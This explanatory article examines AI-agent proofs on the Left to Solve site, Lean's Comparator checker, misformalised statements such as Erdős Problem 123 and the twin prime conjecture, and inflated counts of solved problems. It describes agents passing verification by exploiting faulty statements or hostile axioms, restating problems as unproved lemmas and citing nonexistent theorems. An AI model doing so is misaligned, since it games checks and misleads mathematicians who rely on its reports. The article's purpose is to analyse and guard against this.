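The `#print axioms` command would list `shortcut` and expose the trick. But a Lean file can run its own programs while it compiles, so a hostile file could interfere with the check. The organisation that develops Lean wrote a tool called *Comparator* for this situation. Whoever runs it supplies a challenge file, which contains the trusted statement with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the agent supplies a solution file. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where a program can change very little. It then confirms that the theorem and every definition it depends on are the same in both files, that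 the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof when it rechecks everything from the beginning.

The permitted axioms are normally the three that most of Mathlib relies on. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, as one object. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty. The list excludes `shortcut`, `sorryAx` and the axiom that comes with `native_decide`, a fast way to do large computations in Lean. `native_decide` would help an agent with a finite search, but Adamczewski and Bloom refuse it in their benchmark of Erdős problems because the proof would then depend on Lean's whole compiler as well as its small kernel. They and the organisers of the lean-eval leaderboard accept a solution only if it passes Comparator.

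Comparator's guarantee holds only if the challenge file is trustworthy and nobody has compiled the agent's file on the same machine beforehand, since compiling it could have altered the challenge. Some problems also ask for an answer as well as a proof. If the question is "What is the smallest number with this property?", the challenge file leaves a gap for the number. An agent could fill the gap with "the smallest number with this property" and prove in one line that this is correct. Comparator would accept the file, but nobody would have learned the number. Its developers therefore want a further check, by a person if necessary, whenever a challenge leaves such a gap.

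Baud promises on the front page of Left to Solve that the Lean checker compiles every proof in public. A proof that used the Goldbach trick would compile, so the site presumably checks more than that. The promise is still weaker than what Lean's developers advise. Their manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones and recommends Comparator for both. Nearly everything that agents send to Left to Solve belongs in that category. Because the proofs are public, outsiders can at least run Comparator on them.

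Even then, the trusted copy may be wrong. Jason Rute pointed out in the online discussion by Stephan and colleagues that challenge files are useful because they give everyone the same target, but that somebody may have formalised the target incorrectly.

### Erdős Problem 123

Erdős Problem 123, which carries a $250 prize, shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the question asked. The problem starts with three whole numbers a, b and c that are pairwise coprime, meaning that no two of them share a factor above 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of distinct numbers of the form aᵏbˡcᵐ, none of which divides another. The exponents may be 0. With 2, 3 and 5, for instance, 19 = 9 + 10 is such a sum, but 19 = 1 + 18 is not, because 1 divides 18.

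As worded, the problem allows a, b and c to be any integers from 1 upwards. A literal translation into Lean could look like this:

```lean
def Representable (a b c n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∃ S : Finset ℕ,
    (∀ x ∈ S, ∃ k l m : ℕ, x = a ^ k * b ^ l * c ^ m) ∧
    (∀ x ∈ S, ∀ y ∈ S, x ≠ y → ¬ x ∣ y) ∧
    (∑ x ∈ S, x) = n

theorem erdos_123_literal (a b c : ℕ)
    (ha : 1 ≤ a) (hb : 1 ≤ b) (hc : 1 ≤ c)
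    (hab : Nat.Coprime a b) (hac : Nat.Coprime a c)
    (hbc : Nat.Coprime b c) :
    ∃ N : ℕ, ∀ n ≥ N, Representable a b c n := by
  sorry
```

The first part defines what it means for n to be a sum of the required kind. `S` is a finite set of numbers, so its members are distinct. The three lines below it require each member to have the right form, no member to divide another, and the members to add up to n. The theorem then states that every n from some N onwards is such a sum.

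This theorem is false because it fails when a, b and c are all 1. They are pairwise coprime, since 1 has no factor above 1. Every product of their powers is 1, and a sum of distinct numbers can use 1 only once. The only possible totals are therefore 1 and, with no summands, 0, so no integer above 1 can be written as such a sum.

An agent could write this refutation in a few lines of Lean. Comparator should accept it, because the proof would be valid and would refute exactly the registered statement. But it would not answer Erdős's question, which was obviously not about sums of 1s.

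Replacing `≤` with `<` in the three hypotheses `ha`, `hb` and `hc` repairs the statement by requiring all three numbers to be above 1. Excluding only the case where all three are 1 would leave the theorem false. With 1, 2 and 7, for example, the summands are numbers of the form 2ˡ7ᵐ. A sum can include at most one power of 2, because the smaller of two powers of 2 divides the larger. All the other summands are multiples of 7. The total therefore leaves remainder 0, 1, 2 or 4 on division by 7, so it can never be 3, 10, 17 or any other number that leaves remainder 3.

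The claim can still be true when one of the three numbers is 1. With 1, 2 and 3, every positive integer n has a valid sum. If n is even, doubling each summand in a sum for n/2 gives a sum for n. If n is odd, subtracting the largest power of 3 no greater than n leaves an even number, which can be handled the same way before the power of 3 is added back. For 19 this gives 9 + 6 + 4. The doubled summands are even, so they can't divide the power of 3, and they are too small to be multiples of it. Anyone who repairs the statement therefore has to decide, without help from Lean, which cases Erdős meant to include.

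Colin Snyder, who runs up to 20 AI agents in parallel on open problems, had his system prove the version in which all three numbers are above 1. He named the Lean statement `IntendedStatement`. The condition matters in an early step of the proof, which considers only products whose exponents k, l and m have the same total. If the three numbers are coprime and above 1, one product divides another only if none of its exponents is larger than the matching exponent in the other. Since the totals are equal, the exponents must then all match, so no product in the collection divides a different one. This satisfies the hardest condition in the problem. The step fails with 1, 2 and 7, because 1 × 2 and 2 × 2 both have exponents that add up to 2, and 2 divides 4. Snyder's system still needed a long argument to build wide enough runs of consecutive integers from these products. Someone who submitted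 the refutation with three 1s could also truthfully say that Lean had accepted a resolution of "Erdős Problem 123".

### Zero, subtraction and division

Problem 123 goes wrong because of a case that a mathematician would exclude without thinking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the post in which Kevin Buzzard set out his four questions, gives a similar example. A Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem may look right and compile but still be false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

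Other traps come from Lean's arithmetic. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, including inputs for which mathematicians would normally leave it undefined. For natural numbers, subtraction stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose somebody wants to state the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and writes that there are pairs of different primes p and q, with q as large as one likes, such that p − q is at most 2. Lean accepts this proof:

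```lean
theorem twin_primes_misstated (N : ℕ) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧
      p ≠ q ∧ N < q ∧ p - q ≤ 2 := by
  obtain ⟨q, hq, hprime⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes (N + 3)
  exact ⟨2, q, Nat.prime_two, hprime, by omega, by omega, by omega⟩
```

The proof takes p = 2 and any large prime q. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below 0, so 2 − q is 0, which is at most 2. The proof therefore shows only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid had already proved. Writing `q = p + 2` instead of the subtraction avoids the problem.

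In Lean, dividing by 0 gives 0, which is sometimes harmless. Erdős Problem 68, one of the questions in the benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, is whether the sum of 1/(n! − 1) over all n from 2 upwards is irrational. If someone formalised it with real numbers and started the sum at 0 by mistake, the two extra terms would both be 1/0, and Lean would add 0 for each. But the same rule can make a claim false, such as the claim that each Fibonacci number divided by the one before it is at least 1. The sequence begins 0, 1, 1, 2, and on paper a reader would ignore the first ratio, 1/0. In Lean that ratio is 0, so the claim fails. Many other sequences in the OEIS also begin with 0.

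Whole-number division in Lean also rounds down, which can make a problem trivial. The Erdős–Straus conjecture is that for every n above 2, the fraction 4/n is a sum 1/x + 1/y + 1/z with three different positive integers. If the person writing the Lean statement forgets to specify that these are fractions, Lean rounds 4/n down to 0 for every n above 4. It also rounds 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 down to 0, so an agent can "prove" nearly the whole conjecture with x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4.

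### One question with three answers

Sometimes the original question is unclear and the translator makes no mistake. Erdős Problem 741 starts from a set A of whole numbers whose pairwise sums have positive density, meaning that they make up a nonzero share of all whole numbers. The first part is to determine whether one can split A into two sets so that the sums within each set also have positive density. The share of numbers up to N that belong to a set may settle down as N grows or keep going up and down, so "density" can mean the limit (if there is one), the upper density (roughly the highest value to which the share keeps returning), or the lower density (the corresponding lowest value).

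Tsoukalas and colleagues first ran their agent on a formal statement that defined density as a limit. The agent's result exposed an ambiguity in the wording on Bloom's site, so Bloom changed it to upper density, and the agent then solved that version too. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the answer is no if density means the limit, yes if it means the upper density, and still unknown if it means the lower density. A reader who saw only "Problem 741, part (i): solved" would not know which of these the agent had settled.

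The person who posed a problem can sometimes clarify what they meant, though this is no longer possible for most of Erdős's problems. Ben Green's list includes the question of whether two particular spaces of functions are the same. The agent used by Tsoukalas and colleagues solved it for real-valued functions, but Green told them he had meant complex-valued ones. The team then found a possible counterexample through numerical experiments, and the agent proved in Lean that it works.

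### How often statements are wrong

The best figures on errors in formal statements come from *Formal Conjectures*, the library that supplied most or all of Baud's. Its maintainers sort errors by whether the formaliser mistranslated a clear problem, the source left out a detail, or the source itself was wrong. At least 83 percent of the 291 errors they have fixed were mistranslations. These figures don't give a reliable error rate, because they only include errors that somebody noticed.

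The maintainers audited a frozen set of 100 statements, half of them research results with known proofs and the rest mostly small tests and textbook problems. They found 14 unfaithful statements and treat this as a minimum. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, and four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were weaker than the originals, so proving them could earn undeserved credit, and at most two of these had a trivial shortcut.

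Errors in the formal statement may well be harder to catch for open problems, because a known proof helps to test a statement. Buzzard makes this argument about the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that the company Axiom has proved in Lean. Understanding the statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and when he wrote in November he had not met anybody who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate ones. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, because if one of the definitions were wrong, the theorem would probably be false and Axiom could not have proved it. With an open problem, a surprisingly easy proof suggests that something may be wrong with the statement.

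The library's maintainers use this as a test by regularly running AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, on the whole collection and inspecting whatever it proves or disproves. They mostly find faulty statements. They also ask contributors to prove simple facts about every new definition, and more than a third of the library consists of such facts and supporting lemmas. Tsoukalas and colleagues used a similar check after Gemini translated 492 open questions from the OEIS into Lean. The agent had to prove that the Lean definition produced the correct first few terms of the sequence before it could attempt a conjecture. This catches a sequence that starts in the wrong place, but not a conjecture that misuses the correct sequence. The team therefore reviewed the proofs by hand and counted only the 44 with correct statements and new results.

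A proof of a flawed formal statement can still solve the intended problem. The library's statement of Erdős Problem 124 at first included an extra hypothesis by mistake, which made the problem easier. The AI system Aristotle solved it without using that hypothesis, so the proof also worked for the correct statement.

Adamczewski and Bloom reviewed their 68 statements before the models began. They took 50 from the library, and Bloom chose among the variants where there were several. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom compared each one with the original problem. He curates the Erdős problems, so he is very well placed to judge what they mean. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* still warned that Epoch AI's staff were not Lean experts, that errors might remain, and that the group was looking for more experts to check the statements. Epoch AI hasn't published an error rate.

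Other statements are too long for a quick review. Buzzard reports that a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Clay prize problems, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. He also found that, of the 290 theorems for which OpenAI had published Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code stated the main theorem in these cases, but the phrase "comes with a Lean proof" can easily mislead a reader who doesn't open the file.

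### DeMillo's charge against Left to Solve

Richard DeMillo, a computer scientist, has long argued that proofs need scrutiny by other people. On 2 December he wrote on his blog, Number 10, that many of the proofs Left to Solve's checker had accepted "have already been classified as addressing the wrong mathematical questions". He did not say how many, give an example or say who had classified them, so his post alone is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible.

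A small share of faulty statements can produce a large share of faulty solutions, because faulty statements are much easier for agents to solve. Suppose 2 percent of the 1,939 open problems in Lean on launch day had a trivial shortcut, as in the audit. Agents would probably solve nearly all of these 39 or so problems. Suppose they could also solve 2.5 percent of the rest, the rate at which the agent used by Tsoukalas and colleagues solved Erdős problems in May. That would add about 48 genuine solutions. Roughly 45 percent of all the solutions would then be to the wrong question.

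This estimate may be too high. Agents have improved since May, which raises the number of genuine solutions. The maintainers' regular runs of AlphaProof should also have removed many of the easiest faulty statements before Baud copied them. But the estimate leaves out false statements like the literal version of Problem 123, which an agent could "solve" with a disproof.

The site's categories support at most part of DeMillo's complaint. On launch day, Left to Solve classed most accepted proofs as known results and none as a solution to an open problem. A proof of a known result may be less exciting than a visitor expects, but it doesn't answer the wrong question if the formal statement is faithful. The site's menu also had a page for proofs and credits, which was supposed to record "what kind of result it is". DeMillo may have taken his classification from there. In that case, Baud had already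 separated out the faulty results, and the criticism applies more to his advertising and to newspapers that repeated the largest number than to his records.

The advertising promises too much. Baud tells future solvers, "The proof is checked by Lean, so no one can take it away." This is true of the proof, but a solver can still lose credit for the problem. When a proof exposes a faulty statement in *Formal Conjectures*, the maintainers correct the statement in the next version, and the intended problem remains unsolved. Unless Baud makes the same correction in his copy, agents will keep solving the faulty version.

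At launch, Left to Solve had a page listing problems that were recently settled or "claimed and not yet verified", and another explaining how the site checks, reviews and corrects the papers it publishes about solutions. For a visitor, the most useful addition to any problem's page would be a label showing that somebody who knows the problem has compared its formal statement with the original. One careful comparison is enough for all the agents that later attempt the problem. It can also wait until Lean has accepted a proof, as most of the review by Tsoukalas and colleagues did, so that experts don't spend time on statements that nobody proves.

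The 55,471 open problems without a formal statement will make this harder. An AI system can translate them quickly, as Gemini did with the OEIS questions, but a person who spent ten minutes comparing each translation with its source would need more than 9,000 hours.

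## What the totals of solved problems count

In the eleven days after Left to Solve opened, the reported number of problems solved there rose from 0 to 25,004. The reports don't all describe these problems in the same way.

| Published | Source | Total | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November | Left to Solve | 0 | "open problems solved here so far" |
| 26 November | Left to Solve | 368 | "Lean proofs in all, mostly of known results" |
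| 29 November | 新智元 | over 2,400 | hard problems cracked in 48 hours (translated) |
| 29 November | Kommersant | nearly 2,000 | problems with solutions found and verified in Lean (translated) |
| 1 December | IBTimes UK | 2,616 | "solutions" |
| 1 December | Tom's Guide | more than 2,600 | "math problems" solved "in a single weekend" |
| 8 December | 林 | 25,004 of 62,712 | problems with a completed proof (translated) |
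| 8 December | 林 | 3,093 | open problems with strictly checked statements (translated) |

All these numbers seem to come from the site's own counters, so the agreement between the two reports of 1 December doesn't confirm their figure. Journalists also made mistakes when they copied the numbers. According to 新智元, agents had submitted 241 proofs, of which 1,126 had passed Lean, which is impossible. The same article gives an average of more than 6,000 submissions a day, but its total of nearly 9,000 in 48 hours works out to less than 4,500 a day.

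On launch day, the front page had one counter for open problems solved and another for all Lean proofs, and press figures could have come from either. 新智元 reports 42 open problems solved on the first day, then 860, 909 and 1,557 on the second. The 42 must come from the counter for open problems, because the counter for all proofs already stood at 368. The open-problem counter presumably rose from 0 to 42 later that day. The larger figures probably come from the same counter.

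The 25,004 probably comes from a different counter than the earlier figures. If it came from the same one, agents would have solved about 2,800 problems a day from 29 November, roughly three times their pace in the first three days. That is possible, since the site was attracting more people. But the 3,093 open problems in 林's report fit the earlier figures much better, at only 477 more than the 2,616 of 1 December. Earlier press figures probably covered only open problems, while 林's headline number includes everything with an accepted proof.

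Even the earlier totals must include known results or problems that were formally stated only after the launch. At launch, 1,939 open problems were ready for agents, including P ≠ NP, and by 29 November the site reported more than 2,400 solutions. At least 460 of the solved problems must therefore belong to one of those two groups. Late formal statements would fit Kommersant's remark that most solved problems came from the OEIS, because the catalogue contained many OEIS conjectures that nobody had yet stated in Lean. Somebody, most likely an agent, would have had to translate hundreds of them within three days.

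### Where "nearly 2,000" came from

The launch page prominently displayed the number 1,939, labelled "open problems stated in Lean, provable now". A journalist who didn't know Lean could easily think that Lean had verified 1,939 solutions. Willems warns of the same confusion on his page of Erdős statistics. 林 gives the launch figure as 1,952, which is also "nearly 2,000", perhaps because Baud added a few statements during the day. He then compares it with the 3,093 solved problems as a sign of the community's speed, although the launch figure counts problems that were still open.

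The timing also seems to point to a misreading. Allowing for time zones, Kommersant published its article about five hours after 新智元 had reported more than 2,400 solutions. A newspaper that checked the solution counter just before publication would have given the higher number.

But a journalist may well have checked the count earlier. It rose from 1,557 to more than 2,400 between the second day and the morning of 29 November, so it was "nearly 2,000" at some point in between, probably less than a day before the Russian article appeared. Delays of this length seem to have been common. The 2,616 in the press on 1 December is only about 200 higher than the figure from two days earlier, so it was probably out of date too.

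Two details in the Russian article also suggest that its author had seen more than the launch page. The article puts the catalogue at over 60,000 problems, but on launch day it had 59,396. The article also says that most solved problems came from the OEIS, a claim that would have to come from a list of solved problems or from someone who had seen one. On launch day the front page did not break down solved problems by source, and its counter for open problems stood at 0.

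The newspaper therefore probably reported a real count that was several hours old. The site's public records could settle this. Baud keeps a feed of "every real change of state" and a day-by-day calendar of the attempt, and the proofs are on GitHub with dated uploads. If the records show about 1,950 solved problems on the evening of 28 November, there is no need to assume that the newspaper misread the total. If the total instead jumped from 1,600 to 2,400 in one update, the newspaper could hardly have seen "nearly 2,000" on that counter. Either way, the records would also show which problems the number included.

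### Four kinds of accepted proof

A total of accepted proofs can include four quite different kinds of result.

A **known result newly written in Lean** is a theorem that mathematicians had already proved on paper. In October, Willems counted 576 resolved Erdős problems but only 318 with a Lean solution, so at least 258 resolved problems still lacked one. This group also includes much smaller tasks. One of the launch page's "quickest wins" has the Lean name `OeisA368630.a_1`, which suggests that an agent only has to prove the value of a single term of a sequence. Such a proof can help to test a definition, but it would not normally count as solving a mathematics problem.

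A **variant**, such as a special case of a famous problem, has its own entry. On launch day an agent was working on an open variant from the OEIS about primes of the form n² + s². The original sequence counts the values of s smaller than n that give a prime. For n = 5 these are 2 and 4, since 25 + 4 = 29 and 25 + 16 = 41. The variant's title ends with "without upper bound", which apparently means that s no longer has to be smaller than n. If so, a proof that some s always works would leave the original question open, because that s might not be smaller than n.

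A **disproof through a flawed statement** settles a question that nobody meant to ask. One version of Erdős Problem 123, for example, allows all three numbers to be 1. A disproof of a faithful statement answers the problem as fully as a proof would.

A **new answer to an open question** requires a faithful statement and a solution that was not already in the literature. The second condition can be hard to judge, and Lean does not check it. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from a model reproducing a published solution to a model combining known techniques in a way that amounts to real research. An agent's training data may also have included a published proof without the agent's owner knowing.

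These four kinds can overlap. The first entry on the site's list of quickest wins, for example, is both a variant and a known result.

### The one-point Liouville average

That entry concerns the Liouville function, λ(n), which is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. The number 1 has none, so λ(1) = 1. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, 49 have the value 1 and 51 have the value −1, so the average is −0.02. The theorem is that the average of λ over the numbers up to N approaches 0 as N grows.

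This is closely related to the prime number theorem, which Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved independently in 1896. According to that theorem, the number of primes up to N is approximately N divided by the natural logarithm of N, with a relative error that shrinks to 0 as N grows. Each theorem follows from the other by a fairly short argument.

The zeta function explains the connection. For s greater than 1, it is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n. Euler showed that it is also a product with one factor for each prime p:

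ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … = the product of all 1/(1 − 1/pˢ)

If one multiplies each term of the sum by λ(n), every prime factor contributes a change of sign, and the minus in the product becomes a plus:

λ(1) + λ(2)/2ˢ + λ(3)/3ˢ + … = the product of all 1/(1 + 1/pˢ) = ζ(2s)/ζ(s)

The last step uses the school formula (1 − x)(1 + x) = 1 − x², with x = 1/pˢ.

Mathematicians extend ζ to complex values of s. Because ζ(s) is in the denominator, the quotient becomes infinite wherever ζ(s) is 0 and ζ(2s) is not. A zero with real part 1 would add a wave of height proportional to N to the running total of λ, so the average would keep swinging and never settle at 0. It would also add a similar wave to the count of primes, which would make the prime number theorem false. Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin proved that ζ has no such zero, and both theorems follow from this with some further analysis.

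An agent on Left to Solve doesn't have to repeat all of that. By 2025 there were Lean proofs of the prime number theorem, so an agent with access to one only has to add the short argument that derives the result about λ from it. The Riemann hypothesis, proved in Lean six days before the site opened, implies the much stronger result that the total of λ up to N grows at most slightly faster than the square root of N.

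But the entry's Lean name is `chowla_liouville_conjecture.variants.one_point`, so a visitor could easily mistake its proof for progress on Chowla's conjecture. That conjecture also covers products such as λ(n)λ(n + 1). For this product, the conjecture is that, in the long run, the numbers of prime factors of n and n + 1 are both even or both odd about half the time. The case with a single λ has been known for more than a century and doesn't help much in proving the case with two.

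### An OEIS conjecture and an Erdős problem

The clearest reported example of a new answer is an agent's 37-line proof of the OEIS conjecture about A167481. The conjecture gives a recurrence for alternating weighted sums of central binomial coefficients (1, 2, 6, 20, 70 and so on).

A simple sequence of the same kind shows how such a proof can work. Write C(n) for the central binomial coefficients, so that C(0) = 1, C(1) = 2 and C(2) = 6, and define

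b(n) = C(n) − 2C(n − 1) + 4C(n − 2) − 8C(n − 3) + …

where the sum stops at C(0). The sequence begins 1, 0, 6, 8, 54. Computing a term this way takes longer and longer as n grows, so a rule that needs only the two previous terms would be useful. Two lemmas are enough to find one:

1. b(n) + 2b(n − 1) = C(n), because all the other terms cancel.
2. n·C(n) = (4n − 2)·C(n − 1), which is a standard identity.

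Multiplying the first equation by n turns its right-hand side into n·C(n). The second lemma replaces this with (4n − 2)·C(n − 1), and the first lemma, applied to n − 1, replaces C(n − 1) with b(n − 1) + 2b(n − 2). No binomial coefficients are left, and after some rearranging the result is

n·b(n) = (2n − 2)·b(n − 1) + (8n − 4)·b(n − 2)

For n = 4, the left side is 4 × 54 = 216, and the right side is 6 × 8 + 28 × 6 = 216. The agent's proof for A167481 also combined two lemmas with standard identities, so it probably has much the same structure.

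Open Erdős problems that an agent on the site has settled are harder to find. Kommersant reported that Left to Solve had confirmed some special conjectures from Erdős problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve since the 1940s, but it named none of them. The example in 新智元 is Erdős Problem 999, the Duffin–Schaeffer conjecture. Richard Duffin and Albert Schaeffer posed it in 1941, so Kommersant may have meant this problem. If so, it was wrong to call the stated problem unsolved, because Dimitris Koukoulopoulos and James Maynard had proved the conjecture in 2019.

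The problem starts with a tolerance for every denominator q, which can be any small number. Around each fraction between 0 and 1 in lowest terms with denominator q, one draws an interval that extends by this tolerance on both sides. A number inside the interval counts as well approximated by the fraction. The question is which tolerances are large enough for almost every number between 0 and 1 to lie in infinitely many intervals. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have total length zero.

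One half of the answer is easy. If the intervals' lengths add up to a finite number, the intervals with large enough denominators have a tiny total length and can cover only a tiny share of the numbers. Therefore, almost no number lies in infinitely many intervals. Duffin and Schaeffer conjectured that if the lengths add up to infinity, almost every number lies in infinitely many intervals.

This half is difficult because intervals for different denominators can overlap, and many of them might cover the same few numbers. Koukoulopoulos and Maynard drew a graph in which the points are denominators and a line joins any two whose intervals overlap too much. Such pairs tend to have a large common factor. Roughly speaking, they showed that if the graph had too many lines, a large group of denominators would have to share the same large factor. They could then bound the overlaps directly, and the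 bounds were small enough not to prevent the covering.

Writing this argument in Lean is serious work, but it belongs with the known results. The prize list doesn't provide a better Erdős example either. Between launch day and 29 November, the number of Erdős prizes that Baud advertised fell from 65 to 49, and their total value fell from $31,070 to $26,745. Baud had probably learned that the 16 missing problems were already settled or that their prizes no longer applied. If agents had solved them, he would surely have announced it.

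### How much of the latest total is new

林 reports that the site labeled 3,093 of its 25,004 proved entries (12.4 percent) as open problems with checked statements. The same article says that 39.9 percent of the catalogue has a proof, but the 3,093 solved open problems are only 5.4 percent of the 57,410 open problems at launch. 林 also describes the remaining 37,000 or so problems as untouched, but this number is the catalogue minus the proved entries, so it must include problems that agents tried and failed to solve.

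At least 19,925 of the other 21,911 proved entries were not among the known results in the launch catalogue, which listed only 1,986. Some are probably problems that Baud first listed as open and seems to have reclassified in the first week. Others may be open problems whose formal statements nobody had checked. Some of these could turn out to be new answers, so the true number could be higher than 3,093.

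It could also be much lower. 林 doesn't say who checked the statements or how, and he stresses elsewhere in the article that the process needs no human review. An AI system may have done the checking. That would catch many mistakes, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison by someone who knows the problem.

Earlier work on OEIS conjectures shows how much the counting rule can affect a total. Tsoukalas and colleagues had 492 conjectures translated into Lean and counted 44 as solved after reviewing the proofs by hand. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* reports a later test of several models on the same 492 statements. The best model settled 147, or 30 percent, with a budget of $50 per attempt, and all the experiments together settled 160. Better models explain much of the increase. But the later test used the statements as they were, and its author warned that some might not express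 the intended conjecture, so the totals of 44 and 160 are not fully comparable.

The 30 percent rate makes a total in the thousands believable. At that rate, agents would need to try about 10,300 conjectures of similar difficulty to solve 3,093, and the site had plenty of conjectures to try.

A checked statement also doesn't show that the answer is new. In the *Formal Conjectures* benchmark, 3 percent of the problems listed as open already had a published answer. The same share of the 57,410 problems listed as open at launch would be about 1,700. Agents probably solve such problems more often than other problems, since they may know the published argument or be able to find it. Several hundred of the 3,093 could therefore be old answers that the list's keepers had missed. Somebody would have to search the literature problem by problem to find them.

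## How hard the solved problems are

The totals on Left to Solve don't show whether specialists had tried to solve a newly solved problem for fifty years or nobody had ever tried it. The site's difficulty score doesn't help either, since it ranks the projective plane of order 12 among the easiest open problems. Better evidence comes from tests in which researchers choose the problems and the budget before any agent starts, then report both failures and successes. Three such tests appeared between May and September 2026. Together they cover the OEIS conjectures and the Erdős problems, two of the site's main sources.

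### AlphaProof Nexus and nine Erdős statements

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their system, AlphaProof Nexus, on all 353 Erdős statements then in the *Formal Conjectures* library. They stopped a search if it had found no proof after 3,000 rounds. In their most capable agent, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote draft proofs with gaps, a cheaper model ranked the drafts, and the copies continued from the better ones. The copies could also call on AlphaProof to try to fill a gap. The agent solved nine statements, or 2.5 percent, for a few hundred dollars each.

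These nine statements belong to seven Erdős problems, four of which Adamczewski and Bloom consider unambiguously resolved. The agent settled two of the three parts of Problem 12 and only a variant of Problem 138. In Problem 741, the answer to one part depends on what "density" means.

Some of the nine were still respectable problems. The two parts of Problem 12 had been open for 56 years, and several papers had dealt with it. Another was Problem 125, open since 1996, which was to determine whether a positive share of all whole numbers can be written as the sum of two numbers, one with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only those digits in base 4.

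The sums have gaps wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. For example, 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256. Below 243, the largest number of the base-3 kind is 121 and the largest of the base-4 kind is 85. They add up to 206, so none of the numbers from 207 to 242 is such a sum. The agent used larger and larger pairs of close powers to thin out the sums step by step. It proved that the share of numbers up to N that are such sums gets as close to 0 as one likes for suitable large N. The idea is clever, but a good student can follow it.

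The basic agent later solved the same nine problems but cost more on the hardest ones. Tsoukalas and colleagues did not run it on the other 344 statements, so it might have solved some that the elaborate agent missed.

In many of its best unsuccessful drafts, the agent moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. Telling it not to do this didn't help. In other drafts it relied on "known" theorems that do not exist. Agents on Left to Solve can make the same mistakes when they split a hard problem into smaller steps, so splitting a problem doesn't necessarily bring it closer to a solution.

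### The OEIS conjectures at $50 each

AlphaProof Nexus also settled 44 of the 492 conjectures from the OEIS, or 9 percent. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 statements to general-purpose language models. Each model worked in a simple loop with a command line, a text editor and a display of its remaining budget, but no internet access. It had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $50, and could submit a proof or a disproof. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 conjectures (30 percent), GPT-5.5 settled 26 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 percent. When Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's submissions with Comparator, the model's total fell to 144.

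He also drew a random sample of 100 conjectures and raised the limit to $200. The best model, Claude Fable 5, settled 44 of them.

One of the more expensive solutions concerns the sequence A048153, whose nth term is the sum of the remainders when 1², 2², …, n² are divided by n. For n = 7, the remainders are 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 14. Aspen Meissner conjectured in 2025 that the sum is never more than (n² − 1)/2, which is 24 for n = 7.

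The proof, which cost $86, compares these remainders with those of the negative numbers −1², −2², …, −n². For n = 7 these are 6, 3, 5, 5, 3, 6 and 0, which total 28. Each square's remainder and its partner add up to n, or to 0 if n divides the square, so the two totals together are at most n(n − 1). If the squares never have the larger total, theirs is at most n(n − 1)/2, which is within the conjectured bound. Most of the effort goes into proving that they never do, using methods from analytic number theory that date back to the nineteenth century. An expert might well have proved the conjecture, but it was only about a year old and probably few experts had seen it.

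Each tenfold increase in spending per conjecture raised the share solved by only about ten percentage points. A fixed budget therefore solves more conjectures when it is spread across many of them. At Claude Opus 4.8's rate, spending $50 on each of ten conjectures would solve about three, while spending the whole $500 on one would have perhaps a 40 percent chance of solving it.

Cheap solutions are also the least trustworthy. After Adamczewski announced his results on an OEIS mailing list, in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, readers quickly found two disproofs that did not address the intended conjecture. One mixed up two sequences, and the other used 0 to refute a claim about positive integers. Neither had cost more than about a dollar, and Adamczewski advised readers to be sceptical of any conjecture settled for less than $5. If the rough spending pattern holds at low budgets,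 Claude Opus 4.8 settled about 20 percent of the list for less than $5 per conjecture. Most of its solutions may therefore deserve a second look, though many are probably fine.

### The 68 problems that Bloom chose

For FrontierMath Erdős, the third test, Thomas Bloom picked 68 statements from the 652 problems then open on his site. He wanted the most interesting and apparently difficult ones, and a solution had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. He admits that the choice is personal, and seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, one of his favourite subjects. His list also has Problem 723, which includes the question about a projective plane of order 12.

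Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each statement, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent. The other four models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 from Anthropic, solved none. In repeated runs, GPT-6 Astra solved the same two problems every time, six out of six for Problem 74 and four out of four for Problem 126. It was therefore not just lucky, though two successes against zero would normally be weak evidence that one model is better than another.

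With larger budgets and different settings, GPT-6 Astra solved three more, including Problem 1, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. The problem is to determine how small the largest member of a set of n positive whole numbers can be if no two subsets have the same sum. For n = 4, the set 1, 2, 4, 8 meets this condition, but so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller.

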